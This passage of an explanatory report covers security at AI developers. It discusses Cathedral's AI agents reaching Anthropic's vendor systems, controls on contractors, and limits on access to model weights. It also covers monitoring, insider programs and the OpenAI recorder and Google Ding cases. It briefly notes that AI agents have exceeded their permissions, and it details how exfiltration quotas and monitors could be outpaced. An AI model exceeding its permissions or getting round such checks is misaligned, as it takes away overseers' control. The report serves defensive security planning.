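Anthropic says Cathedral's researchers first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. They then turned to commercial products that Anthropic uses for sales and administration. The 12 hours therefore cover only the successful part of the search, as Le Monde Informatique points out in *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic*. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that neither company has named the products or the flaws.

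*The Washington Post* reviewed a draft report in which Cathedral describes reaching meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts at customers and partners and some basic account records. Anthropic said the researchers didn't reach model weights, source code or users' conversations with Claude.

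These accounts are compatible, since a human resources system would normally contain salaries. Cathedral obtained information, but there is no report that its agents used an unreleased model.

Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, though it is unclear how much it missed. The company cut off access the same day. It also told federal officials and disabled the affected products until their suppliers confirmed a fix, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Post's story. The company had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

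Cathedral called its findings "a wake-up call for every company in America." An unnamed Trump administration official told the Post that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, Chinese hackers might not be far behind (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the national security implications.

Both companies have reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells AI security tools to the government, and one of its founders, Gavin Kliger, was the Pentagon's chief data officer and reportedly took part in its dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic has a reputation for caution to protect. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, read the report at the Post's invitation and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that every company struggles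 with outside applications that connect to its systems, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

Stamos seems about right. The intrusion is poor evidence that someone could steal Anthropic's weights, since several days of direct attacks on its software had failed. It's much better evidence that an attacker can learn about unreleased models without touching the machines that run them. A spy could use staff messages about those models to work out who has access and whom to bribe or trick.

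The companies also disagree about whether Cathedral followed the rules. Anthropic says Cathedral failed to disclose everything it did, while Cathedral says it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. Anthropic's May 2026 rules for its bug bounty, a program that pays researchers for finding flaws, let researchers exploit a flaw only as far as necessary to prove it exists. They must not keep any data and must report any they see by accident.

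Such rules are sensible, but they make it hard to show how serious a flaw is. Reading one message is enough to prove that an intruder can read a company's Slack, but somebody has to read more to find out whether the intruder could also learn about secret models. Outsiders can't judge whether Cathedral went too far without knowing how many records its agents opened, and neither company has published that number.

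It's also unclear whether Anthropic had authorized tests of its suppliers' products. Yildirim describes the work as part of the bounty program, while Chowdhary describes a vulnerability disclosure program, and Anthropic has published separate rules for each. The February 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes any system that a third party owns, operates or controls. The May 2026 bounty rules don't explicitly exclude such systems, although they refer to testing "Anthropic's systems."

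If the exclusion still applied in October, honest researchers had no permission from Anthropic to test the route that worked. Anthropic has a good reason for the exclusion, because it can't authorize an attack on another company's servers. But it could choose suppliers that agree to such tests.

### Controlling access from outside

Most controls on outsiders are the same ones a developer uses for its own staff, but they are harder to apply because another company employs the outsiders and often owns their machines.

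Suppose a data-labeling firm has 300 workers rating answers from a model in training. If they share ten accounts, the developer can't tell which worker sent a request, and anyone who quits still knows a password. Giving each worker a separate account, limited to the model the project needs, lets the developer close one without disturbing the other 299.

The developer often won't hear when someone at another company leaves. Its contract can require the vendor to report departures on the same day, but vendors will forget some of them. Accounts should therefore close automatically unless someone renews them. With a 30-day limit, a person whose departure wasn't reported keeps access for at most 30 days.

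Software credentials should expire much sooner. The malicious code in LiteLLM collected secrets that programs often store and reuse for months, which is long enough for one hacking group to sell them to another. Short-lived keys help less while the malicious code is running, because it can collect each replacement, but this code stayed in LiteLLM for only hours after its discovery.

A vendor can also wait a few days before installing new versions of open-source packages. That might have kept the poisoned LiteLLM out of Mercor. But waiting would also delay security fixes, so the vendor needs a way to make exceptions for urgent ones.

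A developer can also restrict logins to managed devices, which are computers that the developer or the vendor administers, so a stolen password alone isn't enough. This is practical for a few dozen evaluators, but not for all of Mercor's nearly five million experts. A developer can instead have people work on its own platform through a browser, without storing project files on their computers.

When outside workers use the developer's platform, the developer also has its own logs. If requests pass through a vendor's software first, the developer may see only that the vendor sent them. In that case, the contract should require the vendor to attach the user's identity to each request and to let the developer read the vendor's login records.

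Logs can leak too. Intruders took Notion customers' chat transcripts from Fireworks, for example. A record of who used which model, and when, is useful in an investigation and fairly harmless if stolen. The text of the requests is more sensitive, particularly when a partner has been asking about security flaws in its own software. A developer could keep the usage record for years and delete the text after a few weeks, but it would then have less evidence about an intrusion it discovered late.

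Vendor contracts should set a deadline for reporting breaches. Mercor first emailed its experts in early April, about two weeks after the reported attack, and sent its full notice on June 25. A developer can't wait that long, because it needs to revoke credentials and change any naming pattern that has leaked. It should require vendors to notify it as soon as they suspect a breach. Vendors should require the same of their own suppliers, or the developer won't hear about a break-in like the one at LiteLLM until it has spread.

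RAND's rule is that a supplier's security should match the organization's own. Otherwise, an attacker will go through the supplier, and the developer's spending on its own defenses will be largely wasted. Taken literally, the rule is hard to meet, because a developer that wants to stop state intelligence services can't expect the maker of its meeting software to stop them too.

The rule makes more sense when applied to what each supplier can reach. A host that holds the weights needs protection as strong as the developer's own. If a maker of meeting software can't offer that, staff shouldn't use its product to discuss an unreleased model. Some will use it anyway because it's convenient, so the developer should give them a secure alternative nearly as easy to use.

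### What tighter access would cost

A developer could admit fewer outsiders, but if nobody outside the company can test a model before release, the public has to take the developer's word for what the model can do.

Evaluators sometimes need risky access to a model, because testing only the public version, with all its safeguards, may miss what the model could do for someone who gets around those safeguards. They don't need a copy of the weights, since the developer can run the model on its own servers and give named testers access for the length of the test.

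Close monitoring can also weaken a test. If the developer reads every question an evaluator asks, it could train the model to do well on those questions. The developer could agree to record only who used the model and when, and leave the text with the evaluator. But it would be less likely to notice a thief using an evaluator's account, because it couldn't see that the questions had changed. For a model with dangerous abilities, a reasonable compromise is to store the text where the developer's training teams can't read it and open it only if something looks wrong.

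Defenders have a similar claim to early access. Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, including much that is legitimate. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access with fewer blocks for security professionals who qualify. Each team applies for the tier that suits its work. This applies least privilege to customers and is better than a single tier that gives everyone the most permissive version, but it still increases the number of accounts worth stealing.

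Partners in Project Glasswing used early access to find many vulnerabilities, but Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October, six months after the launch, that this hadn't reduced cyber risk enough. It said finding flaws had become easier than ever and contrasted this with the work of verifying them. If verification is the bottleneck, giving the model to another hundred organizations may help less than giving the existing partners more engineers to check and fix what they find.

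Partners can also share what they learn without sharing the model. Anthropic at first required Glasswing partners to keep their findings inside the program. In May 2026 it began letting them share findings, tools and code with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, provided they followed responsible disclosure standards (Quartz, 2026). A maintainer who receives a good report can fix the flaw without access to the model.

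A developer that wants to cut outside access should therefore start with the access that contributes least to safety. The Mercor attackers came in through a software package, and Cathedral through business applications. Stricter limits on those would have hindered evaluators and defenders very little. In the Mythos case, a per-model limit on the contractor's account wouldn't have denied access to any evaluator.

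## Who inside a developer can touch the weights, and how is that limited?

Contractors mostly need a model's answers, but some of a developer's own staff have to create the weights, change them and move them between machines. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) note in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which describes Google DeepMind's approach, that building a large model takes many teams, so many people have access to its weights. A developer can give fewer people access, and it can let people work on a model without being able to copy it.

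### Why so many teams want access

Training engineers save checkpoints so they can restart a training run after a machine fails. Fine-tuning teams load a checkpoint and train it further, for example to refuse dangerous requests. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model produces its answers, record the numbers that pass between its layers. Evaluators ask the model questions. Deployment engineers compress the model and copy it to the servers that run it for customers.

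Few jobs at a developer require a copy of the weights. Even a fine-tuning team, which has to change the weights, doesn't need to read them. Deployment engineers have to copy the whole model, but probably not every day. But the easiest arrangement is to put every checkpoint in shared storage that the whole research group can read. Nobody has to wait for permission, but an attacker who steals one researcher's login can also read every checkpoint.

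RAND's SL2 benchmark lets a model's whole development team access the weights, but it requires the weights to stay on servers, not laptops. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, though this would probably become less common. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and that some were well behind. Developers may have improved since then.

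### Identity, permission and approval

At SL1, staff can log in with a password and a code from a text message or an app. An attacker can get both by luring someone to a fake login page. SL2 requires a hardware security key, a small device that confirms its owner's identity to the real site and won't work on a fake one. RAND wants staff to use the key for every sensitive interaction, or at least to use it again after a short gap, such as 60 seconds, so that a thief who takes over an open session can do little with it. Sensitive interactions include opening the weights and changing any code or setting that affects their security.

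After the system identifies a person, it checks what that person may do. At SL1 a few broad roles, such as engineering and human resources, are enough, but an engineering role might cover every checkpoint the company has. At SL2 the security team tracks which people, devices and programs can reach what, and frequently removes permissions they no longer need, since few employees volunteer to give up access. Shah and colleagues describe a dedicated team that does this continuously and also watches how each person uses their access, because a sudden change can be an early sign that an attacker has tricked someone.

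OpenAI built an internal tool called AccessManager to steer staff away from broad roles. According to OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, an employee searches for the resource they need, and GPT-4 suggests roles that would grant access to it. A person checks the suggestion, and some roles need approval from several people. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reports that grants expire and that access to unreleased weights requires multiparty approval.

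OpenAI also restricts what employees may know. Under a policy called "information tenting," they can work only on projects they have clearance for, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. While OpenAI was developing o1 under the codename Strawberry, only people with clearance could discuss it in shared office space. The Financial Times report also describes biometric checks and a rule that internal systems stay offline unless someone approves a connection. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) notes that the report relied on unnamed people close to the company.

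Some staff found tenting almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, as quoted in Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. This suggests that the early tents didn't follow least privilege very well, because an engineer who needed one fact about a model would have had to learn everything about it or go without. OpenAI has since refined the policy. Thiergart argues that the extreme compartments typical of secret US government programs would reduce AI developers' productivity too much. Tenting protects information more than weights, since a person inside the tent might still be able to copy the weights file.

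Time limits on access are a cheaper safeguard. At SL3, RAND recommends that nobody have persistent access, so people have to keep renewing their permissions. Suppose 40 researchers each need the weights on ten days a year. If their access is permanent, an attacker who steals any of the 40 logins can use it on any day. If access expires after each day of use, only about one of the 40 has access on an average day (400 researcher-days spread over 365 days). Time limits do less to stop a dishonest researcher, who can wait until they next have access.

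An attacker could also use a stolen login to request a new grant, so each request should need a second person's approval. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which an employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get someone else's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. An attacker who takes over one account is less likely to reach the weights, because they must also fool or corrupt a second person. Anthropic's shorter summary, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, presents this approach as an established practice at other security-conscious organizations.

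Requiring a second person to approve access only helps if that person reviews the request carefully. If employees can choose their own approver, they will probably choose a friend, and a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it. The system could pick someone from a pool of people who understand the work, and show them which checkpoint the employee wants, for how long and why. The developer also needs an approver on call at night. Otherwise staff will ask for an emergency bypass, which an attacker could use too.

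The two-person rule also has to cover the code around the weights, or one engineer could switch off the access check. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code, and adds a review by security staff that may cause significant delay. RAND also warns against features that let someone force a change through or edit the files directly. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. That saves time, but a model shouldn't count as one of the two people, since a single flaw in it could affect every review.

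In May 2025, Anthropic was still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls. The standard it was applying, ASL-3, also didn't cover theft by "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Two-person approval makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic didn't promise that it would stop them. Outsiders can't easily follow what has changed since, because the public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* leaves out some details, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about current protections. Every full-time employee can read the full version.

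### Using the weights without being able to copy them

Someone approved to read the weights can still copy them, so at SL3 RAND wants even authorized staff to reach them only through software that makes copying difficult. Shah and colleagues also want to limit how many people can access the weights on their own. They say this requires interfaces through which teams can do ordinary machine-learning work, and which the company can then harden against attack.

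RAND suggests three designs. One offers a small set of commands that the security team has checked. Evaluators can send and receive text, but fine-tuning needs more. A fine-tuning program runs an example through the model, measures how far the result is from the desired one, and works backward to find how each weight should change. With these commands, the researcher's program would send in an example as a list of numbers and receive the output of the model's last layer. It would then calculate corrections to that output and send them to the server, which would carry them backward through the model and return corrections for the input. The researcher would never see the weights. Researchers can learn more about a model from these numbers than from text, and only trusted researchers would have these commands.

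Choosing safe commands is hard. Even a command that returns a single weight can leak the whole model, because a program can call it repeatedly. A one-terabyte model with two bytes per weight has 500 billion weights, so a program that made 100,000 calls a second would have them all in 58 days. RAND also warns against letting researchers supply any formula they like for scoring the model's errors, because a dishonest engineer could write one that returns the value of a weight as the score.

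For research that doesn't fit a fixed set of commands, RAND suggests a server where researchers can run any code on the weights but can take out only a little data, for example one gigabyte a month each. The number of researchers with a quota matters as much as the size of the quota. At one gigabyte a month, one person would need 83 years to copy a one-terabyte model, but 50 people working together would need only 20 months, and less for a compressed copy.

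The third design is an isolated room where engineers can do anything with the weights. The computers there have no network connection and no working ports, and engineers can't bring phones or storage devices in or out. They could still leave with handwritten notes or what they remember, but that would be a tiny fraction of a model. RAND considers this design promising for the most flexible work, but more expensive and harder to scale.

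All three designs would disrupt existing work. RAND acknowledges that many current workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, give users full access to the weights. Developers would have to rewrite those tools or move them to a protected environment. The output-limited server may be the best choice for an interpretability team, because the team's code must read much of the model but often produces results small enough to fit in a chart.

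A restricted interface also gives attackers a new target, because anyone who can edit its code could add a command that returns the weights. RAND recommends keeping this code simple, using as little outside software as possible, and frequently comparing the running version with a protected reference copy. The developer needs to fix any difference, even an accidental one.

### What a stolen laptop would yield

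Suppose a researcher at the fictional developer wants to fine-tune a checkpoint of its unreleased model, Basalt, on 5,000 good answers to medical questions. The checkpoint takes up one terabyte, or 250 gigabytes when compressed.

| Step | Direct file access | Restricted interface |
|---|---|---|
| Getting permission | The researcher joins a group that can read every checkpoint, with no end date. | The researcher names one checkpoint, gives a reason and gets a colleague's approval for three days. |
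| Setting up | The researcher copies the checkpoint to a research machine and puts the compressed version on a laptop for quick tests. | The checkpoint stays on its server. The researcher prepares the 5,000 examples. |
| Training | The researcher's program reads and changes the copied weights. | The program sends examples and corrections, and the server changes the weights. |
| Saving the result | The new checkpoint goes wherever the researcher puts it. The old copies remain until someone deletes them. | The server saves the new checkpoint in central storage and records it. The researcher can test it by asking it questions. |
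| Losing an unlocked laptop | The thief gets the compressed model, and perhaps a login that can download other checkpoints. | The thief gets the examples, code and notes. With a live session and the security key, the thief can also use the model until the grant ends or the developer revokes it. |

If the laptop is locked and its disk encrypted, an ordinary thief probably gets nothing useful in either case. The table covers a worse situation, such as the theft of an unlocked laptop with the security key still plugged in. Malware could give an attacker similar access without a theft that anyone would notice, by waiting for the researcher to log in and use the key.

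A thief who steals a laptop with direct access to Basalt's weights gets the weights. If the laptop has only the restricted interface, the thief gets some information and some unauthorized use of the model. They could also try to reconstruct Basalt from its answers, but would have at most three days to do it.

A developer could also keep the file on a server but let the researcher read it directly. The laptop would then hold no weights, as SL2 requires, but a thief with a live session could start downloading them. The amount stolen would depend on how soon someone noticed and on any limit on data leaving the server.

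### How many people should have access?

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some insisted that a developer can't secure its weights without cutting the number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

Restricting access to a small group leaves fewer people for an attacker to bribe, trick or hack, and a security team can know 20 people far better than 500. But if those 20 had to run every experiment for several hundred researchers, work would slow down badly. Some researchers would probably respond by keeping private copies, which would be worse than giving them supervised access.

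Restricted interfaces ease this conflict because a person can have one kind of access without the others. RAND's SL3 benchmark sets no cap on ordinary questions to a model, but it allows only up to 100 people to run their own code with limited output, 50 to work with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Someone who wants to limit access to 20 people and someone who wants to give it to several hundred could both accept this arrangement, as long as they agree on which kind of access they are counting.

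A developer counting the people with access to its model weights has to include everyone who could take a copy. System administrators, engineers who maintain the interface and people who hold encryption keys may be able to reach the weights without appearing on any list of researchers. If a developer counts 20 researchers but leaves out 30 administrators who also have access, the real number is 50.

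Limiting the number of people with access also doesn't limit the software they run. A researcher might run 50 AI agents under one login, and the developer would still count one person. Shah and colleagues propose treating an AI system as an untrusted insider and controlling its access accordingly. An agent should have its own identity and fewer permissions than the person who started it, and it shouldn't be able to approve anyone's request for the weights.

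It is hard to check where a developer stands in this dispute. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multiparty approval and detailed logging among its protections for unreleased weights. Only authorized staff can reach the weights through an interface, and OpenAI limits the rate of access and regularly reviews who has it. But the framework doesn't specify how many people are authorized, so the number could be 20 or 2,000.

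### Copies, logs and alarms

Approvals and interfaces protect only the copies of the weights they cover. Under RAND's SL2, researchers can copy weights to another server if the same protections apply there, and the developer has to block other copies or regularly search its network for them. At SL3, the developer keeps the weights in a few central locations, perhaps one each for training, research and production, and researchers can't add another. The developer doesn't use the machines that store the weights for less secure work, or share those machines with other companies the way cloud customers often do.

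A developer sometimes needs another full copy of the weights, for example to open a new data center. At SL3, several people have to approve it, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. They approve a fixed number of copies, and the system records each one.

A useful inventory would list where each copy is, who is responsible for it, what it is for and when to delete it. The deletion date matters because a team that saves one checkpoint from each of five experiments a day will have more than 1,800 after a year, and nobody will remember what most of them were for. The developer also has to look for copies that aren't on the list. It can find exact copies by comparing the files' digital fingerprints, but compressing or splitting a model changes its fingerprint, so the search should also include any unusually large file.

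At SL1, logs record which account opened the weights and when. At SL2, RAND calls for a record of every sensitive interaction, in a system where staff can add entries but not edit them, so an administrator who steals a model can't erase the evidence. At SL3, people read a sample of the records, and software looks for unusual activity such as longer connections, a jump in data volume, or output that isn't readable text. The software also has to add up activity across sessions and users. Otherwise, a thief who takes one gigabyte in each of 1,000 sessions will look like someone making many small requests.

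Unusual activity can be hard to define in a research lab. Every training run loads a full checkpoint, so reading a terabyte isn't suspicious in itself, and the monitoring software has to check where the data is going. A restricted interface makes monitoring easier because legitimate replies should be far smaller than the model.

False alarms are another difficulty. If staff make 20,000 requests a day and the software wrongly flags one in 1,000, the security team gets 20 false alarms a day and may stop taking them seriously. Anthropic says two-person approval helps because it leaves less activity to monitor. If only ten people open the weights in a week, someone can read all ten justifications and compare each one with what the person did.

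## What can a malicious insider take, and how are insiders caught?

A restricted interface can stop employees from copying a model's weights, but some of what they need to know for their jobs is also worth stealing, and they can take it without copying a large file. The main court cases against AI developers' own staff involve documents and conversations, and none is known to have involved a frontier model's weights.

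### Knowledge that fits in a conversation

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company using two-year-old techniques would need about eight times as much computing power as one using the latest.

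Many of these techniques would fit in a two-page note of about 5 kilobytes, which is 200 million times smaller than a one-terabyte model. Under RAND's suggested limit of one gigabyte a month per researcher, one person would need decades to steal that model but could take 200,000 such notes in a month. Some techniques are much larger, such as a custom training system, which may need tens of thousands of lines of code that nobody could memorize. But the study found no strong link between how valuable a technique is and how easy it is to defend.

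A developer can keep its weights on a few servers, but it can't confine its technical knowledge that way. A training recipe may exist in code, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who developed it. A thief could copy the code, steal the document or get one of those people to talk, so protecting only the code would still leave two ways to get the recipe.

The study, which RAND published in July 2026, lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as RAND's work on weights. Six are new:

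- surveillance from outside a building
- recorders or cameras hidden inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder
- former employees
- "elicitation," or drawing secrets out of someone through seemingly innocent conversation
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets

The researchers consulted 20 experts, mostly through a workshop in May 2025. The experts considered human intelligence operations, such as bribery and elicitation, the most serious threat. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees or exposed passwords, because these attacks rely on the developer's mistakes. The scores are rough because the researchers built a five-point scale by combining ratings that were only yes or no.

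Someone who falls for elicitation leaks information by accident, not out of malice. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly, and a researcher at a conference dinner may not realize that a detail is secret. Training can help prevent such accidents, but it won't stop someone who wants to leak secrets.

Internal AI tools can also spread secrets within a company. A coding assistant that can read all of the company's code might suggest a secret technique to an employee who isn't permitted to see it. The assistant should therefore be able to read only what its current user may read.

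### Five levels of protection for knowledge

The study defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which correspond to RAND's five levels for weights. The table gives examples of what each level adds.

| Level | Added measures | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private internal copies of AI models for testing, and software that detects intrusions on important devices. | Small. |
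| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, security training, exit procedures, and protection for whistleblowers. | Small. |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments, screening of new staff, monitoring of behavior, spot checks, and a ban on personal devices for AI research. | Noticeable. |
| ISL4 | Two-person access to the most sensitive information, rules on foreign travel, mandatory vacations, and review of publications. | Likely to change how the organization operates. |
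| ISL5 | Government-style clearances, no remote work on protected techniques, and living quarters on site. | Severe. |

A compartment is a group of people and systems with access to one set of secrets. Suppose a training method has five parts, and a different team of 40 knows each one. An attacker who bribes one person gets one part, whereas without compartments any of the 200 people could give away the whole method. But somebody has to combine the parts, and researchers often get ideas from other teams' work. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the top compartments, which the study calls particularly challenging for AI research.

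The experts disagreed about whether the stricter measures were worthwhile, though they generally agreed that the measures were expensive and the security need was real. Their value therefore depends on the technique being protected. Asking staff to live on site seems excessive for a technique that a rival will probably discover within weeks, but ISL3 seems reasonable for most of a leading developer's unpublished techniques.

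They also disagreed about physical security. Some people from traditional cybersecurity questioned the need for measures such as soundproof rooms, while most people from intelligence agencies thought they were essential for defending against states. A 2026 incident at OpenAI suggests that at least one physical measure, searching rooms for hidden recorders, is worth the money.

### The recorder at OpenAI

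On September 30, 2026, an OpenAI team that looks for surveillance equipment found an audio recorder in a conference room where executives often discussed unpublished research and product plans. Forlini (2026) reports in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* that the recorder was plugged into the back of a television and hidden with toilet paper. OpenAI said the device had advanced encryption and a data transfer method meant to avoid detection.

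The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9, and the company fired the engineer the same day. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), office cameras had shown the engineer near the conference room about six times in September, though the engineer had no authority to use it. OpenAI then put a camera inside the room. The FBI says it recorded the engineer coming in and checking behind the television. The engineer had also allegedly left a bag containing identification and another recorder elsewhere in the building.

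The search of the room found the device, and the other evidence helped connect it to a suspect. Prosecutors say the engineer planted it around September 28, so it was probably in place for only about two days. The FBI also says the engineer had used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms and where executives met. Employees look up meeting rooms all the time, so an alarm for every such question would be useless, even though these questions look suspicious in hindsight.

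OpenAI had already removed the recorder and was coordinating with the FBI when the engineer returned to the room on October 5. Forlini describes the return as a continued breakdown in security, which may be unfair because the FBI may have wanted to see who came back for the recorder. OpenAI says it restricted the engineer's access to systems and parts of the office before the arrest, but the public reports don't include the timing of each step.

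The engineer pleaded not guilty on November 6 to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a dispute over the engineer's links to Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said the Saudi government paid for one-way tickets for the engineer's wife and child, and that a Saudi military officer later booked them another flight. The defense said the officer was a relative by marriage and that the wife had left because of a visa problem.

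Judge Alex Tse refused bail in October but approved release on a $1 million bond on November 24. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defense had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't over, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026) reports. The trial is due to begin in January 2027. The bail ruling doesn't decide the engineer's guilt, and prosecutors can win on the recording charge without proving spying for a government.

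OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. At that time, neither the company nor the FBI had found evidence of a leak.

### The Google documents

Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, took far more material, and Google took far longer to notice. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* reports that Ding removed more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023. Prosecutors said he moved the pages to a personal cloud account. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the pages described the hardware and software of the data centers where Google trains large AI models, and that some covered chip designs.

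According to the March 2024 indictment, Google's monitoring detected that Ding had uploaded more files in early December 2023, and a Google investigator questioned Ding about them. Later that month, Google learned that Ding had presented a startup at an investor conference in Beijing. It then searched the records of Ding's network activity and found the earlier uploads, about 19 months after the first one. Google apparently already had those records, but it didn't find the earlier uploads when it detected the December one.

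In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on August 20, finding insufficient evidence that Ding intended or knew the theft would benefit China's government. Chhabria let the theft counts stand but described the conduct as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

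On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, Miller (2026) reports. Ding is appealing the conviction, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on a related business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

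Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the secrets to anyone. If Ding never used or shared them, the harm to Google may have been small, although a company can't control who reads its documents once they are in a personal account.

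Companies can also sue former employees, which lets them ask a court to block the use of their secrets without waiting for prosecutors to act. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that the engineer had copied confidential information about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The complaint gives only xAI's account.

Court cases overrepresent insiders who left evidence. Ding's uploads appeared in Google's records, and the recorder at OpenAI was a physical object. An engineer who remembers a technique and uses it at a new job leaves neither kind of evidence. They may not even know the technique was secret, since an employer's secrets are hard to separate from the general skills people are free to take with them.

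### What an insider program does

An insider program is a company's system for preventing, detecting and dealing with misuse by its own people. It should cover contractors, one of whom reportedly helped outsiders use Mythos Preview. AI agents working at AI developers have also exceeded their permissions, which is another reason to give them their own identities and limits.

The program starts with vetting, in which a developer can check applicants' identities, work histories and outside business interests. Vetting helps against what RAND calls candidate placement, in which a government trains its own people to win sensitive jobs, but it can't predict who will later become angry or need money. Two of the spies RAND cites, Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen, had security clearances and worked for US intelligence and law enforcement agencies. Montes spied out of political conviction and Hanssen for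 money.

Companies therefore keep monitoring people after hiring them. Monitoring software can flag an engineer who suddenly opens another team's design documents, for example. Most alerts will involve innocent people. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, three of whom are stealing secrets. If the software flags 90 percent of the thieves and 1 percent of everyone else in a year, that is about three thieves and 30 innocent people. So an investigator should first check quietly for an ordinary explanation, such as a new assignment.

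Staff should know that this monitoring exists and what it covers. Some potential thieves will give up if they expect the developer to notice, and honest employees are less likely to feel betrayed if they have been told about the monitoring. The developer can keep the exact alarm thresholds secret. A determined thief may still memorize secrets or photograph a screen, but those methods are slow for large amounts of material.

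When an employee resigns, the developer should close their accounts, collect their devices and remind them what they must keep confidential. It should also review what they copied, going back further than their last few weeks. Ding reportedly removed the last of the 2,000 pages in April 2023, about eight months before resigning, so a review of the final month could have found the December upload but missed all of those pages.

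Integrity tests check whether people follow the rules when they don't expect to be checked. A simple test is to look for secret documents left on desks. In a more intrusive one, a tester poses as a recruiter, offers money for internal information and sees whether the employee reports the approach. Mandatory vacations can also work as a kind of test, because whoever covers for the absent employee may notice something odd.

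The study adds canary traps at ISL4, which are false details planted to trace a leak. A developer might give five teams five different launch dates, so that a date in a news report points to one team. The false details should be harmless, because a fake research result could waste colleagues' time or lead them to a bad decision.

Colleagues may notice trouble before any software does, so they need a confidential way to report it. Employees also need a safe way to report their own mistakes. RAND describes blackmailers who persuade someone to break a minor rule, then threaten to expose them unless they do something worse. A company that fires everyone who admits a small violation makes that threat more powerful. It would do better to treat early admissions leniently and reserve severe punishment for people who hide what they did.

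### Privacy, nationality and whistleblowers

Monitoring can easily extend too far into employees' lives. The stricter levels include rules on social media and a duty to report relationships, which would affect hundreds of honest people for every thief they stopped. A developer can reasonably log what people do with its documents and models, but has a much weaker claim to know about their relationships. The developer could limit monitoring to work systems, delete records after a set time and require a second person's approval before an investigator reads anyone's messages.

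Such limits might have missed evidence in the OpenAI case. The FBI says the engineer used a spouse's account to ask a chatbot about building and encrypting recorders. The reports don't name the chatbot. If another company ran it, OpenAI couldn't have seen those questions. If it was ChatGPT, OpenAI would have had to search a customer's private conversations to investigate an employee. That kind of search is better left to a criminal investigation supervised by a court. OpenAI found the recorder anyway by checking its own conference room.

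Another objection is that insider programs encourage suspicion of foreign staff. The engineer in the OpenAI case is a Saudi citizen and Ding is Chinese, so a security team might be tempted to watch people from those countries more closely. A serious argument for considering foreign ties is that a government can threaten an employee's relatives at home or offer the employee a reward for returning.

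But nationality is a poor way to choose whom to watch. Suppose a developer employs 1,000 foreign citizens and 2,000 US citizens, and that three in 1,000 of the foreign citizens steal secrets, compared with one in 1,000 of the US citizens. If the developer watched only its foreign staff, it would miss two of the five thieves and put 997 innocent people under suspicion. Some of those people would probably leave for a rival and take what they know with them.

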